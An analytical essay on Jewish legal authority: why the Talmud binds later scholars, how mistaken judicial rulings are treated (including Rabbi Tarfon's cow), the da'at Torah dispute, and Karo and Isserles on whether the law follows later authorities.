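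Some Jews never accepted the Talmud. The Karaites, who rejected rabbinic tradition, became the most lasting of several dissenting movements in the early Middle Ages. Posen Library's *Early Medieval Law and Religious Observance* describes the spread of that tradition as "not simple or uncontested". Maimonides knew this, since he lived among Karaites in Egypt. The Jews of Ethiopia kept the laws of the Torah without having the Talmud. Maimonides could answer that the Karaites had broken away from a people that was already bound, but this answer does not work for the Ethiopian Jews, who had never been asked to accept the Talmud. If "all Israel" means only those Jews who accepted the Talmud, then the claim that all Israel accepted it is true by definition and proves nothing.

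It is also unclear what people were accepting. Landes notes that in the centuries when the Talmud's authority was spreading around the Mediterranean, many Jews knew it only through digests, anthologies and sermons. Geonim or members of their circle wrote several of the digests. A community that lived by a digest such as *Halakhot Gedolot* accepted the Talmud as a later scholar had summarized it. This makes it harder to maintain Maimonides's distinction between a Talmud that everyone accepted and geonic rulings that only some accepted. The Talmud's text also varied, because scholars in the geonic period still passed it on orally. Maimonides once traced a mistake by the geonim to a faulty copy of the Talmud and checked the text against two scrolls he judged to be about five hundred years old.

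All this counts against Karo's picture of a decision taken on the day the Talmud closed. It counts less against Maimonides' account, which gives no date. By his time rabbinic Jews from Spain to Iraq treated the Babylonian Talmud as final and argued their cases from it. If acceptance means this continuing practice, it could have grown over several centuries without a founding meeting. But then a judge is bound only because his community and its scholars still treat the Talmud as final, and if they stopped doing so, no earlier agreement would bind them.

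### Whether people can bind themselves to a mistake

A reader raised a deeper objection with Michael Abraham, an Israeli rabbi who writes on philosophy and Jewish law, and Abraham replies in *Kesef Mishneh, Laws of Rebels 2:1*. Citizens can agree to obey a parliament because its laws are whatever their representatives decide, but Jewish law is supposed to be what God commanded. If a scholar concludes that the Talmud misunderstood a command, the reader asked, how can an agreement among people oblige him to follow the misunderstanding?

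Abraham borrows his answer from Nissim of Gerona, a fourteenth-century Spanish authority, who asked why a rebellious elder must obey the Sanhedrin when he knows that it is wrong. Nissim replied that obeying a mistaken ruling does harm, but so does disobeying the court. Abraham suggests that God wants the community to have some way of settling its disputes together, and that once it has adopted the Talmud, God expects people to follow it even where it is mistaken. Otherwise, Abraham adds, nobody would have to obey a majority of the Sanhedrin either, and no dispute could end.

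This is a good argument for having some final authority, but it does not show that the authority must be the Talmud, or that a community which chose it could never change its choice. Abraham also accepts a limit on obedience. When another reader asks about a man who is certain that the high court was wrong to permit a forbidden fat, Abraham agrees that in principle the man should not eat it, and that his duty to obey is a matter of public order. If the same holds for the Talmud, its closing restricts what a scholar may rule more than what he may believe.

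The other difficulty, that ancestors agreed on behalf of people not yet born, troubles traditional Jews less. They already hold that the covenant at Sinai bound later generations, and the verse in Esther that Karo echoes mentions descendants too.

### The decline of the generations

The rival explanation for the Talmud's authority is that later scholars may not dispute earlier ones because the earlier ones understood more. This explanation does not depend on anyone's consent. It is usually based on two passages in the Talmud. In one (Shabbat 112b), Rabbi Zera reports the saying that if the earlier sages were sons of angels, we are sons of men, and if they were sons of men, we are like donkeys. The Talmud adds that these are ordinary donkeys, unlike those of two famous early saints.

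In the other (Eruvin 53a), Rabbi Yohanan says that the minds of the early sages were like the doorway of the Temple's entrance hall, which was twenty cubits wide. Those of the later sages were like the doorway of the sanctuary, which was ten, and ours are like the eye of a fine needle. By "early" he meant a tanna such as Rabbi Akiva, who had died only about a century before him. Babylonian amoraim then describe themselves even more harshly. Abaye compares their learning to a peg being forced into a wall, Rava compares their reasoning to a finger pressed into hard wax, and Rav Ashi says that they forget as easily as a finger goes into a pit.

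These sayings express humility, and they may well explain why amoraim were reluctant to contradict tannaim. But if being lesser than an earlier generation legally barred disagreement with it, a fourth-century amora could not dispute a third-century amora, yet amoraim do so constantly. A gradual decline also cannot explain why the law draws a line after the Mishnah and another after the Talmud.

Yom Tov Lipmann Heller, a seventeenth-century commentator on the Mishnah, thought the decline had exceptions. He repeats Karo's answer about the two closings, but in the abridgement of his commentary, Sefaria's *Ikar Tosafot Yom Tov on Mishnah Eduyot 1.5*, he also gives an example of a later sage, Rabbah, who was greater than an earlier one, Rav Judah. He relies on a passage (Berakhot 20a) in which later amoraim remark that Rav Judah's generation studied only the laws of damages, while they themselves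 study all six parts of the Mishnah. They add that when Rav Judah took off one shoe to begin a fast for rain, it rained, but when they cry out, nobody listens. In this passage, the earlier generation seems holier but less learned.

Abraham Isaiah Karelitz (1878–1953), known as the Hazon Ish after the title of his books, combined the explanations from decline and acceptance. In an exchange with Wasserman, he wrote that the generation after the Mishnah deferred to the tannaim because it saw how far its own understanding fell short and knew it could not reach a truth that every tanna had missed. It was not doing them a favor. Once its sages recognized this, they had no right to dispute the tannaim. In his view, the same thing happened after the Talmud.

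This explanation answers the objection about truth. The later sages deferred because they had concluded that they were the ones mistaken wherever they disagreed with the earlier sages, so they were not agreeing to follow possible mistakes. It also explains the two dividing lines better than a steady decline does, if understanding dropped especially steeply at those points. But it depends on a strong claim about the ability of everyone who came later, and Heller's example makes that claim hard to defend. It is also hard to reconcile with Rava's instruction that a judge must go by what his own eyes see, unless that instruction applies only to questions the earlier era left open.

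Menachem Kellner argues in *Maimonides on the "Decline of the Generations" and the Nature of Rabbinic Authority* (1996) that Maimonides did not believe the generations decline. He points out that Maimonides followed Aristotle in holding that species keep the same capacities, so people cannot be born with steadily weaker minds. On Kellner's reading, the talmudic sages drew their authority from their institutions and the people's acceptance, and did not need to be superior human beings to have it.

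Maimonides's account of lost learning supports him. In the *Guide of the Perplexed*, as Buchman shows, Maimonides blames the ignorance of his age on conquerors who robbed the Jews, killed their scholars and destroyed their books. War and persecution can end, and they don't weaken anyone's mind. Maimonides also praises Joseph ibn Migash, who died when Maimonides was a small child, and Buchman takes this praise to rank ibn Migash above his predecessors.

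A passage in Maimonides' introduction to his commentary on the Mishnah is awkward for Kellner. Maimonides quotes Rabbi Yohanan's line about the eye of the needle and says that it is even truer of his own time, citing Isaiah's prophecy that "the wisdom of their wise men shall perish". But in the *Guide* he quotes the same verse as a prediction of what the persecutions would do. He clearly thought that his contemporaries knew less than the sages of the Talmud, but he need not have thought them incapable of knowing as much. Whichever view he held, he explained the Talmud's binding force by its acceptance, not by the inferiority of later scholars.

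### Whether a closed era could be reopened

The explanations have different consequences for the future. If the Talmud is final because later scholars understand less, nobody can dispute it until a generation as great as the amoraim arises. A vote of the whole people would not change this, because voting would not improve their understanding.

If the Talmud is final because the people accepted it, later scholars cannot overrule it, however able they are. A scholar might understand a verse better than Rav Ashi did and still have no right to rule by that understanding. In principle, an equally wide new agreement could give him that right, but it is hard to see how scattered communities could reach one without a central court.

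Maimonides expected the Sanhedrin to return. His rule that a later high court may reinterpret the Torah has no exception for interpretations in the Talmud, so, read literally, it would let a restored Sanhedrin revise them. Karo, however, says that nobody has permission to dispute the Talmud, and he does not exempt a restored Sanhedrin. Wasserman's theory fits better with revision, because it gives the Talmud the authority of a high court, and another high court could overturn its interpretations.

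Abraham Isaac Kook, the first Ashkenazi chief rabbi of Palestine under British rule, proposed a narrower rule in a letter that Ziring reprints. He started from the Mishnah (Eduyot 1:5), according to which minority opinions were recorded, even though the law follows the majority, so that a later court that prefers one can rely on it. Kook concluded that a later court may overturn an interpretation if at least one member of the original court dissented. A unanimous interpretation has the force of an enactment, which only a greater court can undo. Kook was writing about rulings of the high court. If his rule also applied to the Talmud, a restored Sanhedrin could reopen the Talmud's many disputes more easily than the points on which its sages all agreed.

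No court exists that can overrule the Talmud, so later scholars have had to change the law by interpreting the Talmud or by arguing that circumstances have changed. Phillips contends that the Tosafists, Rashi's successors, did this more readily than Maimonides, who usually recorded the conclusion of the main Talmudic discussion of a subject and set aside passing remarks elsewhere. Eliyahu Krakowski, who reviewed Phillips's book, thinks the two methods were not very different. One of Phillips's examples is the biblical ban on intermarriage, on which both sides claim to follow the Talmud. Maimonides follows the main discussions and applies the ban to marriage with any non-Jew, while the Tosafists use a remark from another tractate to limit the biblical ban to the seven nations of ancient Canaan.

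Another of his examples concerns whether a groom should recite the Shema, the declaration of faith that Jewish men say every evening, on his wedding night, when he is likely to be distracted. Maimonides allows it if the groom is sure that he can concentrate. The Tosafists understood the Talmud to say that he should not recite it, but they ruled that he should. They wrote that in their day nobody concentrated properly on any night, so a groom who left out the Shema would seem to be boasting about his devotion the rest of the year.

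## Rabbi Tarfon's cow and the reversal of mistaken rulings

Late in the first century or early in the second, Rabbi Tarfon, one of the leading tannaim, ruled that a cow with no womb could not be eaten, because Jews may not eat an animal with a defect that will kill it within a year. The cow was fed to dogs. The case then came before the sages at Yavneh, where the rabbis had regrouped after the fall of the Temple, and they ruled that the cow had been fit to eat. A doctor named Todos had reported that no cow or pig left Alexandria until its owners had cut out its womb, so that foreign buyers could not breed from it. The animals survived, so losing the womb could not be fatal.

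Rabbi Tarfon expected to give up his donkey to pay for the cow. "Your donkey is gone, Tarfon," he said, in the translation on AlHaTorah, an online library of Jewish texts. Rabbi Akiva told him that he was a recognized expert, and that such an expert does not have to pay for his mistakes.

The Mishnah tells this story (Bekhorot 4:4) to illustrate a rule about judges. If a judge finds for the wrong party, or calls a pure thing impure or an impure thing pure, his ruling stands and he must compensate the loser out of his own pocket. An expert is exempt from paying because, Rashi explains, nobody can ask him why he took a case without knowing the law. Lamm and Kirschenbaum, in *Freedom and Constraint in the Jewish Judicial Process* (1979), contrast the liability of non-expert judges with American law, under which the Supreme Court had recently protected a judge who approved the sterilization of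 a fifteen-year-old girl.

The same chapter deals with an amateur who inspects a firstborn animal. Such an animal belongs to a priest, who may slaughter it for food only if it has a lasting blemish. If the priest slaughters it on the amateur's word, he must bury the meat, and the amateur pays him half the value of an ox or a quarter of the value of a sheep or goat. Rashi explains that the amateur does not pay in full because an expert might have refused to permit the animal, in which case the priest would have lost nothing.

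### Why the owner lost his cow

The Talmud asks why Rabbi Akiva needed to mention expertise. The Mishnah says elsewhere (Hullin 54a) that an animal without a womb is fit to eat, so Rabbi Tarfon had contradicted explicit law, and such a ruling is void. Rashi explains that if the cow had still been alive, Rabbi Tarfon could have withdrawn his ruling and permitted it. Since the ruling had no legal force, whoever fed the cow to the dogs because of it was responsible for his own loss. The Talmud answers that Rabbi Akiva was giving two reasons. The ruling was void, and even if Rabbi Tarfon had made the other kind of mistake, an expert would not have had to pay.

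This argument works only if the owner fed the dogs. The Mishnah's wording suggests that Rabbi Tarfon fed them himself, but Ohr Somayach's *Bechorot 23*, a study guide from a Jerusalem academy, concludes from the Talmud's discussion that the owner did.

The result is hard on a man who asked a great scholar and followed his ruling. It also means that a judge may pay less for the worse mistake. This makes sense in a lawsuit, because when the ruling is void the winner returns the money, which usually leaves no loss for the judge to cover. It works badly when nothing is left to return, as with the cow.

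It is also historically uncertain whether Rabbi Tarfon contradicted explicit law. Judah ha-Nasi compiled the Mishnah about a century after the case, and the sages at Yavneh seem to have relied on a doctor's report rather than an existing rule. Unless scholars already knew the rule by heart, the question was still open when Rabbi Tarfon ruled, and only his standing as an expert excused him.

### The two kinds of error

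The Talmud uses the distinction to reconcile two passages of the Mishnah. Under Sanhedrin 4:1 a court may reverse its decision in a money case, but under Bekhorot the mistaken ruling stands. Rav Sheshet, a Babylonian amora, explained (Sanhedrin 33a) that the court reverses the decision if the judge erred in explicit law (to'eh bi-devar mishnah) and lets it stand if he erred in weighing opinions (to'eh be-shikul ha-da'at).

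A judge errs in explicit law when he overlooks a source that settles the question and would have led him to rule the other way. *Erroneous rulings*, a chapter in a collection edited by Hanina Ben-Menahem, Arye Edrei and Neil Hecht, cites the twentieth-century decisor Meshulam Rata, who compared this error to a mistake about the facts. In one example of a factual mistake, from an early rabbinic text, a court announces on a cloudy Sabbath that the sun has set and people may work. The sun then comes out, which means the announcement never counted as a ruling.

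Rav Papa defined error in weighing opinions with a single case, in which a judge rules by the less followed side of an unresolved dispute between two tannaim or two amoraim. Asher Gulak, a historian of Jewish law, read this case as one example of a wider class of errors in a judge's reasoning. Ben-Menahem reads it as the whole definition, so the judge's only error is departing from what other judges do. Lamm and Kirschenbaum find that the legal literature overwhelmingly kept to Rav Papa's narrow case, which favors Ben-Menahem's reading.

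Suppose a lender holds a borrower's cloak as security. Two amoraim disagree about whether such a loan is still due, and most courts follow the one who says it is. A judge who does not know of this practice follows the other, takes the cloak from the lender and returns it to the borrower. Under Rav Sheshet's rule, the borrower keeps the cloak, and the judge, unless he is an expert, pays the lender for the loss.

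It matters that the judge moved the cloak himself. The Talmud reports in the name of Rav that the Mishnah makes a judge pay only when he took property from one party and gave it to the other with his own hands. Otherwise he has caused the loss only indirectly, by speaking, and not all the sages held people liable for that. The Talmud gives strained explanations to fit the Mishnah's other cases to this reading. A judge who wrongly declares food impure pays if he touched it with a dead creeping animal to put the matter beyond doubt, and one who wrongly declares food pure pays if he mixed it with the owner's pure food.

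Two conflicting rulings can both stand, even about one estate, when neither judge can prove the other wrong (Sanhedrin 29b). A miser nicknamed "the mouse lying on the denarii" announced on his deathbed that he owed money to certain men. After he died, they claimed it from his heirs. Courts discount such statements because people sometimes invent debts to avoid looking rich. But Rabbi Ishmael son of Rabbi Yose thought a dying man has no reason to pretend, and he ordered the heirs to pay. After the heirs had paid half, the creditors went to Rabbi Hiyya to claim the rest. He refused because he thought dying men pretend too. They asked whether they had to return what they had received, and he told them to keep it because a sage had already ruled.

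According to *Erroneous rulings*, the two sages disagreed about human nature, and Rabbi Hiyya could not show that his colleague was mistaken, so he could act on his own view only in what was still before him. Likewise, in ritual questions, once a sage has declared a thing forbidden, a colleague may not permit it, though he may permit the next one like it. Asher ben Yehiel advises a second sage who disagrees to tell the first that he is not permitting what the first forbade, since he cannot make him retract. But if the second sage can prove that the first overlooked explicit law, he should make him retract.

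### The judge's standing and the parties' consent

Rav Sheshet's rule applies regardless of who the judge was or whether the parties chose him. Maimonides takes both into account (*Laws of the Sanhedrin*, chapter 6), and Karo largely follows him in the part of the *Shulhan Arukh* on judges who err (Hoshen Mishpat 25). When a judge errs in explicit law, the court reverses the ruling if it can. If it cannot, for example because the winner has gone overseas or dogs have eaten the meat, the judge pays nothing, since he meant no harm. When a judge errs in weighing opinions, the result depends on the judge.

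| Who judged | What follows from an error in weighing opinions |
|---|---|
| An expert who had a license from the exilarch (the head of Babylonian Jewry) or the parties' consent | The court reverses the ruling. If it cannot, he pays nothing. |
| An expert who had neither, or a non-expert whom the parties accepted to judge by Torah law | If he handed over the property himself, the transfer stands and he pays. If not, the court reverses the ruling, and he pays only if it cannot. |
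| A non-expert whom the parties did not accept | He does not count as a judge. Either party may take the case to a proper court, even if he ruled correctly, and he is liable for damage that he did. |

Consent can thus replace a license for an expert. It also lets a non-expert bind the parties, but he must still pay for his mistakes.

The table departs from Rav Sheshet's simple rule by letting a court reverse some errors in weighing opinions. This may be because somebody has to compensate the loser. Where the judge pays, the winner can keep what he has, but a licensed expert pays nothing, so the loser can recover only from the winner.

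### Whether ignoring the geonim is an error in explicit law

Much therefore depends on what counts as explicit law. Maimonides applied the term to well-known laws, such as those stated outright in the Mishnah or the Talmud. In twelfth-century Provence, Zerahiah ha-Levi reported an older scholar's view that nobody could any longer err in weighing opinions, because the Talmud or the geonim had by then settled every question, so any judge who went wrong had contradicted explicit law. Zerahiah disagreed, writing that a judge's error was one in weighing opinions unless the ruling clearly contradicted the Mishnah or the Talmud.

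Abraham ben David defended the older scholar, arguing that a judge had erred in explicit law if he had not heard of a geonic ruling and would have changed his mind on hearing it. He thought much the same applied to a judge who knew the ruling and rejected it based on his own reasoning, since he denied that anyone in his day could dispute a gaon in this way.

Suppose a man loses a case over money because the judge has never seen a geonic responsum in his favor. On Abraham's view, the ruling is void and the man recovers his money from the winner. On Zerahiah's view, Rav Sheshet's rule lets the winner keep the money, and the loser is compensated only if the judge is liable. Abraham's view protects litigants from ignorant judges, but it also voids the rulings of learned judges who considered the geonic view and found it wrong.

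To settle this question, Asher ben Yehiel, in his rulings on Sanhedrin (4:6), distinguished a judge who does not know of an earlier decision from one who rejects it. He agreed with Abraham only about the first, whose ruling he treated as an error in explicit law. The second may rely on his own proofs, except against the Talmud itself. For decisions made after the Talmud, Asher's test is whether the judge would retract his ruling once he saw what he had missed.

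Asher relies on the maxim about Jephthah and Samuel, which in its original setting is about obedience (Rosh Hashanah 25b, translated on Sefaria). The passage also pairs Gideon with Moses and Samson with Aaron, and its lesson is that everyone must obey even the least distinguished person once he has become the community's leader. Asher uses the public's duty to obey its judge to argue that the judge may disagree with earlier authorities.

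The maxim alone does not establish Asher's conclusion, because people may have to obey a present judge even if he is bound by earlier rulings, just as people in other legal systems obey lower courts that must follow higher ones. Asher also needs to show that the geonim held no office above later judges, and he would probably have said that only the Talmud has that rank. Abraham, the Israeli rabbi who defended the Talmud's finality, notes in a lecture that Asher's rule could lead to anarchy in practice, and that only a scholar fit to rule may therefore use it.

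Later scholars nevertheless kept expanding what counted as explicit law. Lamm and Kirschenbaum report that many Sephardic authorities treated a ruling against Maimonides's code as an error in explicit law. Late medieval authorities gave the same status to rulings in the *Shulhan Arukh* that its main commentators had not disputed and, for Ashkenazi Jews, to dissenting opinions that Isserles had approved. Isserles himself sided with Asher in his gloss on Hoshen Mishpat 25, letting the scholars of each generation reject the codes' rulings as long as they did not contradict the Talmud.

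### Whether to obey a court that is wrong

The maxim about Jephthah is part of the Talmud's discussion of a court that had apparently made a mistake. In early rabbinic times, each month began when witnesses told the court they had seen the new moon, and the court's declaration set the dates of the festivals. Rabban Gamaliel, who headed the court at Yavneh, once accepted two witnesses who said they had seen the moon at its proper time, although nobody could see it the next night. Rabbi Dosa ben Horkinos called them false witnesses and asked how people could testify that a woman had given birth when her belly was between her teeth the next day. Rabbi Joshua agreed with him. Rabban Gamaliel ordered Rabbi Joshua to come to him with his staff and his money on the day that was Yom Kippur by Rabbi Joshua's own reckoning, when carrying them would be a sin. Rabbi Joshua went, and Rabban Gamaliel stood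 up, kissed him, and called him his master in wisdom and his student in obedience.

Rabbi Joshua obeyed, but he is not described in the story as changing his mind. The story is weaker evidence about other kinds of law, because the Torah leaves it to people to proclaim the festivals. Rabbi Akiva used this point to console him, arguing that the dates the court proclaims are the festivals whether or not it identified the new moon correctly. A court does not have the same power to make forbidden food permitted.

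The early sources seem to conflict on such cases. Deuteronomy 17:11 forbids Jews to turn aside from the high court's sentence to the right or to the left. The *Sifre*, an early rabbinic commentary on Deuteronomy, requires obedience even if the judges show you that right is left and left is right. The Jerusalem Talmud (Horayot 1:1) requires obedience only when they tell you that right is right and left is left.

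Tractate Horayot of the Mishnah, which deals with mistaken rulings, comes closer to the Jerusalem Talmud. If a court permits something that the Torah forbids, an ordinary person who relies on the court need not bring a sin-offering. But a member of the court, or a student fit to rule, must bring one if he knew that the court was wrong and still acted on its ruling. The Babylonian Talmud (Horayot 2b) explains that this counts as an unintentional sin, even though he knew that the act was forbidden, because he mistakenly believed that the duty to heed the sages covers their errors too. It adds that, on the majority view, even the ordinary person must bring an offering.

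The Israeli scholars Avi Sagi and Ze'ev Safrai see two rival ideas of authority in these texts. In Horayot, judges' authority comes from their knowledge of the Torah and fails when they are wrong. In the *Sifre*, judges have a power to command that does not depend on being right. *Erroneous rulings* offers a way to reconcile the texts by applying Horayot to a court that contradicts settled law, and the *Sifre*, like the law of the rebellious elder, to a court that has decided an open question. On this reading, the distinction between the two kinds of error in a lawsuit also sets the limits of obedience to the high court.

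The Mishnah's details support this reading. Horayot concerns a mistake that the court itself may later discover, while the elder's case begins with a dispute that the local courts could not settle. An elder who denies that the Torah commands phylacteries (the small boxes with verses that men wear in prayer) is not guilty of rebellion, though one who adds a compartment is. Rashi explains that the denial does not count as a ruling, since anyone can look the commandment up in a schoolhouse. Under Horayot, a court's announcement that the Torah has no Sabbath likewise does not count as a ruling.

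The two sides may disagree, however, about which kind of error has occurred. The dissenter says that the court has contradicted settled law, and the court replies that the question was open. In the seventeenth century, Issachar Eilenburg told the dissenter to obey if he only thinks the court is wrong, and to disobey if he knows it is. This is a poor test because both sides can feel certain.

Nahmanides had a better answer. He wanted even a scholar who was sure that the court was mistaken to obey it, because otherwise disputes would multiply and the one Torah would become many. But the scholar must first bring his objection to the court and debate it with the judges, and he must follow them only after a majority has rejected it. The matter is then decided by a hearing rather than by the scholar's own certainty, and a clear source would presumably persuade the judges. But this requires a high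 court, which the Jews no longer had when Nahmanides wrote.

### The dispute over da'at Torah

For roughly the last two centuries, many Orthodox Jews have held that they owe leading rabbis a wider deference, called *da'at Torah* ("the view of the Torah"). Yuter (1993) describes the doctrine in *Review Essay*, which reviews a book containing a long study of it by Lawrence Kaplan. Adherents believe that the greatest scholars' grasp of the whole Torah lets them discern God's will on social policy as well as law. Agudat Israel, an organization of traditionalist Orthodox Jews, has a council of such scholars. Followers have invoked the doctrine to forbid membership in rabbinic bodies that include non-Orthodox rabbis and to keep young Israeli women out of national service.

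Eliyahu Dessler, a twentieth-century Orthodox teacher, based this deference on the *Sifre*. He wrote that we must listen to the sages even when they call right left, and must never say that they have erred, because his own sight is "null and void" beside their clear minds and the help God gives them. He considered a lack of this self-negation the root of all sin.

Kaplan argues that the doctrine of da'at Torah is modern. He builds on Gershon Bacon, who sees it as a means of defending Orthodoxy against secular forces, and on Mendel Piekarz, who traces the present use of the term to nineteenth-century Hasidic circles. Yuter agrees that da'at Torah is not a valid norm of Jewish law, though he grants that it strengthens religious life among those who accept it. He also faults Kaplan for sarcasm and for not saying what part rabbis should play in communal policy instead. He adds that neither Moses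 Feinstein nor the Hazon Ish ever invoked da'at Torah in his responsa, although its supporters claim both men. This is good evidence for Kaplan, because responsa are where a decisor would cite a rule he meant others to follow.

Dessler asks for more than the *Sifre* does. He applies its words about the high court's rulings to great scholars who do not sit on that court. He also asks people to believe that the scholars are right. Nobody asked this of Rabbi Joshua, and even the law of the rebellious elder let a scholar keep teaching that the court was wrong.

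Abraham separates authority that rests on expertise from authority that rests on office. A patient takes a doctor's advice because the doctor is probably right, but a citizen must obey a judge even when the judge is wrong. Dessler appeals to expertise when he says that great scholars see more clearly, which is a reason to trust them unless there is strong evidence that they are mistaken. The scholars could bind people despite a mistake only if they held an office like the Sanhedrin's.

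A defender of Dessler can reply that a layman is a bad judge of what counts as strong evidence. In Horayot, only a trained scholar is expected to notice that a court has erred, which gives this reply some support. But the reply is strongest in matters of law, which scholars have studied. Whether young women should do national service also depends on what the service is like and how it affects them, and a scholar cannot learn that from the Talmud. Yuter quotes a remark attributed to Meir Kagan, an influential rabbi of the early twentieth century, that views picked up from the marketplace or the newspapers cloud a scholar's da'at Torah. If the remark is really his, Kagan would not have accepted this argument.

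## Isserles against Karo on whether the law follows later authorities

On weekday mornings an observant Jewish man ties one phylactery to his arm and sets another on his head. Joseph Karo rules in the *Shulhan Arukh* that he recites one blessing for both, but Moses Isserles, in his gloss on the same paragraph (Orah Hayyim 25:5), requires a second blessing for the one on the head. The difference matters because a blessing contains God's name, and reciting one the law does not require uses that name in vain.

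Both practices rest on a statement in the Talmud (Menahot 36a) by Rava and his colleague Abaye that a man recites one blessing if he has not spoken between putting on the two phylacteries, and two if he has. Isaac Alfasi and Maimonides took these numbers to cover the whole procedure, so a man who keeps silent recites only one blessing. Rabbenu Tam took them to cover only the head phylactery, whose blessings are added to the one for the arm, so a man who keeps silent recites two in all. Asher ben Yehiel agreed with Rabbenu Tam.

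Karo and Isserles chose differently among the same commentators. Karo followed the majority of Alfasi, Maimonides and Asher, which for tefillin means reciting one blessing. Isserles held that the law follows the later authorities (hilkheta ke-batrai), which favors Asher, who wrote about a century after Maimonides. Isserles's gloss reports that Ashkenazi Jews recite two blessings. He was apparently not certain that they were right, because he advises adding, after the second, the words people say when they fear they have recited a blessing in vain.

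### Karo's majority of three

Karo came from Spain, which expelled its Jews in 1492, when he was a small child. He later settled in Safed. Jewish Virtual Library's *Codification of Law* describes conflicts that the migrations of that period caused between newcomers and established communities with other customs. Karo complained that the one Torah had become many, and he set out to restore a uniform law.

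He began with the *Beit Yosef*, a long commentary on the *Tur*, the fourteenth-century code by Asher's son Jacob. It collects the Talmudic sources and the opinions of thirty-two leading authorities, and he later put his conclusions into the *Shulhan Arukh*. Where at least two of Alfasi, Maimonides and Asher agree, he follows them, unless most other scholars disagree and custom follows those scholars. If only two of the three discuss a question and they differ, he follows the majority of five more authorities (Nahmanides, Solomon ben Adret, Nissim of Gerona, Mordecai ben Hillel and Moses of Coucy). If none of the three discusses it, he follows the majority of the well-known scholars.

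Karo admitted that the proper way to decide the law was to test each opinion against the Talmud, but he thought this would take far too long because there were so many questions to settle.

Karo's majority is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three votes were not independent. By his own account, Maimonides hardly ever disagreed with Alfasi. Where both had ruled, they would nearly always outvote Asher, the only one of the three who had trained in Germany. Washofsky also notes that, according to many observers, the *Shulhan Arukh* tends to follow Maimonides even when Alfasi and Asher both disagree with him.

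The choice of method could matter more than the choice of authorities. After Asher's death, Toledo required its judges to follow Maimonides except where Asher disagreed with him. Asher's son Judah criticized this enactment because his father had opposed deciding the law in this way. Under the enactment, a man would recite two blessings over his phylacteries, while under Karo's rule he recites one, although both methods rely on Maimonides and Asher.

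Isserles was a young rabbi in Kraków when he heard about Karo's *Beit Yosef*. He had been writing his own digest of rulings, also arranged around the *Tur*, and had reached the laws on the portion of dough that Jews set aside for the priests. He was afraid he had worked for nothing. But when he studied the *Beit Yosef* he found reasons to continue, and he turned his digest into a shorter work that also corrected Karo's.

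Isserles objects mainly to Karo's method. In *Darkhe Moshe (The Ways of Moses)*, he complains that Karo follows whatever two of his three chosen scholars agree on and disregards other major scholars, even though the three are early authorities. This ignores the rule, which Alfasi himself accepted, that the law follows the later source even when a pupil disagrees with his teacher. Isserles adds that most of his region's customs were built on this rule, so Karo had in effect "discarded all of the customs in these countries".

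Isserles also accuses Karo of inconsistency, citing two places in the laws of the Sabbath where Karo departed from the majority of his three authorities, and one in civil law where he followed Maimonides alone against Alfasi and Asher. Three lapses in a work of that size prove little, especially as Karo had allowed for exceptions. The complaint about custom is more serious, because Karo's exception for custom applied only where most scholars also disagreed with his three authorities. Alfasi and Maimonides, neither of whom had ever lived in an Ashkenazi community, could therefore together overrule an Ashkenazi practice.

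Isserles returned to the point in the preface to his glosses on the *Shulhan Arukh*, which appears in English in the Posen Library's *Mapah (Tablecloth) to Shulḥan ‘arukh*. He feared that students would follow Karo's rulings without knowing that anyone disputed them, so he noted the views of the later authorities beside Karo's text. Where the practice of his own communities differed from Karo's ruling, he wrote "This is the custom."

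### A rule of the geonim and how it spread

The rule that Isserles relied on began as a way to settle disputes between sages of the Talmud. Washofsky translates an early version from *Seder Tanna'im ve-Amoraim*, a geonic guide to the sages and their methods. Suppose the general rule is to follow scholar A whenever he disagrees with scholar B. If later amoraim share B's opinion, the law is instead "in accord with his view." In this version the later sages only choose between two views that earlier sages had already put forward, but their choice overrides the general rule.

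By the usual account, the rule starts with Abaye and Rava in the middle of the fourth century. Citing Asher, Menachem Elon explains in Jewish Virtual Library's *Authority, Rabbinical* that the law follows the earlier scholar in disputes from before their time and the later scholar in disputes from their time onward. He also notes that some geonic sources apply the rule to earlier generations.

Two Israeli rabbis have argued over whether Maimonides accepted the rule. Zalman Nehemiah Goldberg rejects the proofs that Maimonides did not accept it, and finds that he sides with the later sages even in disputes from before Abaye and Rava. Goldberg may be right about the sages of the Talmud, but his conclusion is hard to extend to post-Talmudic scholars. Maimonides let the better explanation prevail whatever its date, and when he advised people who could not decide between two scholars, he did not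 consider which one lived later.

In the eleventh century, Alfasi used the idea that later authorities prevail to choose between the two Talmuds. At the end of his digest of tractate Eruvin, he considers whether a person may knock on a door on the Sabbath. In the Babylonian Talmud, Ulla hears a man knocking and accuses him of profaning the day, and Rabbah answers that the sages forbade only musical sounds. Some scholars before Alfasi had forbidden knocking because of the Jerusalem Talmud. Alfasi relied on the Babylonian Talmud because it was later. He reasoned that its sages had known the Jerusalem Talmud better than he did and would not have permitted knocking unless they were sure that the stricter statement was unreliable.

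Alfasi's argument assumes that the Babylonian sages had access to the Jerusalem Talmud, which many modern scholars doubt. The sages knew many teachings from Palestine, since travelers such as Ulla carried them, but they may never have seen the finished work. If they had not, Alfasi could still prefer the Babylonian Talmud because Jews everywhere had accepted it, but he could not claim that its sages had considered the Jerusalem Talmud and rejected it.

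Alfasi was comparing two Talmuds, but medieval scholars went much further and applied the rule to disputes among themselves and their recent predecessors. Jacob ben Asher followed it in the *Tur*, where he generally decides by Alfasi but prefers his father, Asher, when Maimonides or another authority disagrees with Alfasi. According to Elon, he did so because Asher was the last authority to know both the German and the Spanish scholars' opinions and to decide between them. In the fifteenth century Joseph Colon, a leading authority in Italy, applied the rule even to a pupil who disagrees with his own teacher. Later writers applied it to a single scholar who disagrees with several earlier ones.

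These extensions bring the rule into conflict with two older principles, that the law does not follow a pupil against his teacher and that it follows the majority. Under them, a single later scholar could prevail over a whole school of earlier ones, which is roughly the opposite of what Karo's method allows.

### Why the later scholars should prevail

Asher's reason was that later scholars knew the earlier scholars' arguments as well as their own and considered both when they decided. Colon turned this into a presumption. He wrote that if later scholars had studied an earlier opinion and did not follow it, this was a sign that they knew it was unreliable on the point in question.

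His presumption helps a judge who has no proof of his own, the judge the rule seems to serve worst. Such a judge cannot weigh the arguments, but he can rely on someone who has. Similarly, if a patient's second doctor has read the first doctor's report and still disagrees, the patient has some reason to follow the second, even if the first is more eminent.

But a much less able doctor might have read the report and misunderstood it. Asher's reason is therefore compatible with the decline of the generations only if the decline is moderate. A scholar may be somewhat weaker than his predecessors and still come closer to the truth, because he starts from their work. If the gap is as wide as in Rabbi Yohanan's image of the needle's eye, the later scholar's disagreement is more likely to be a mistake.

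The reason for the rule also limits it. According to Elon, a later opinion prevails only if its author had weighed the earlier one and could support his own view with proofs that his contemporaries accepted. This version of the rule is narrower than Isserles's summary, in which the earlier source is disregarded.

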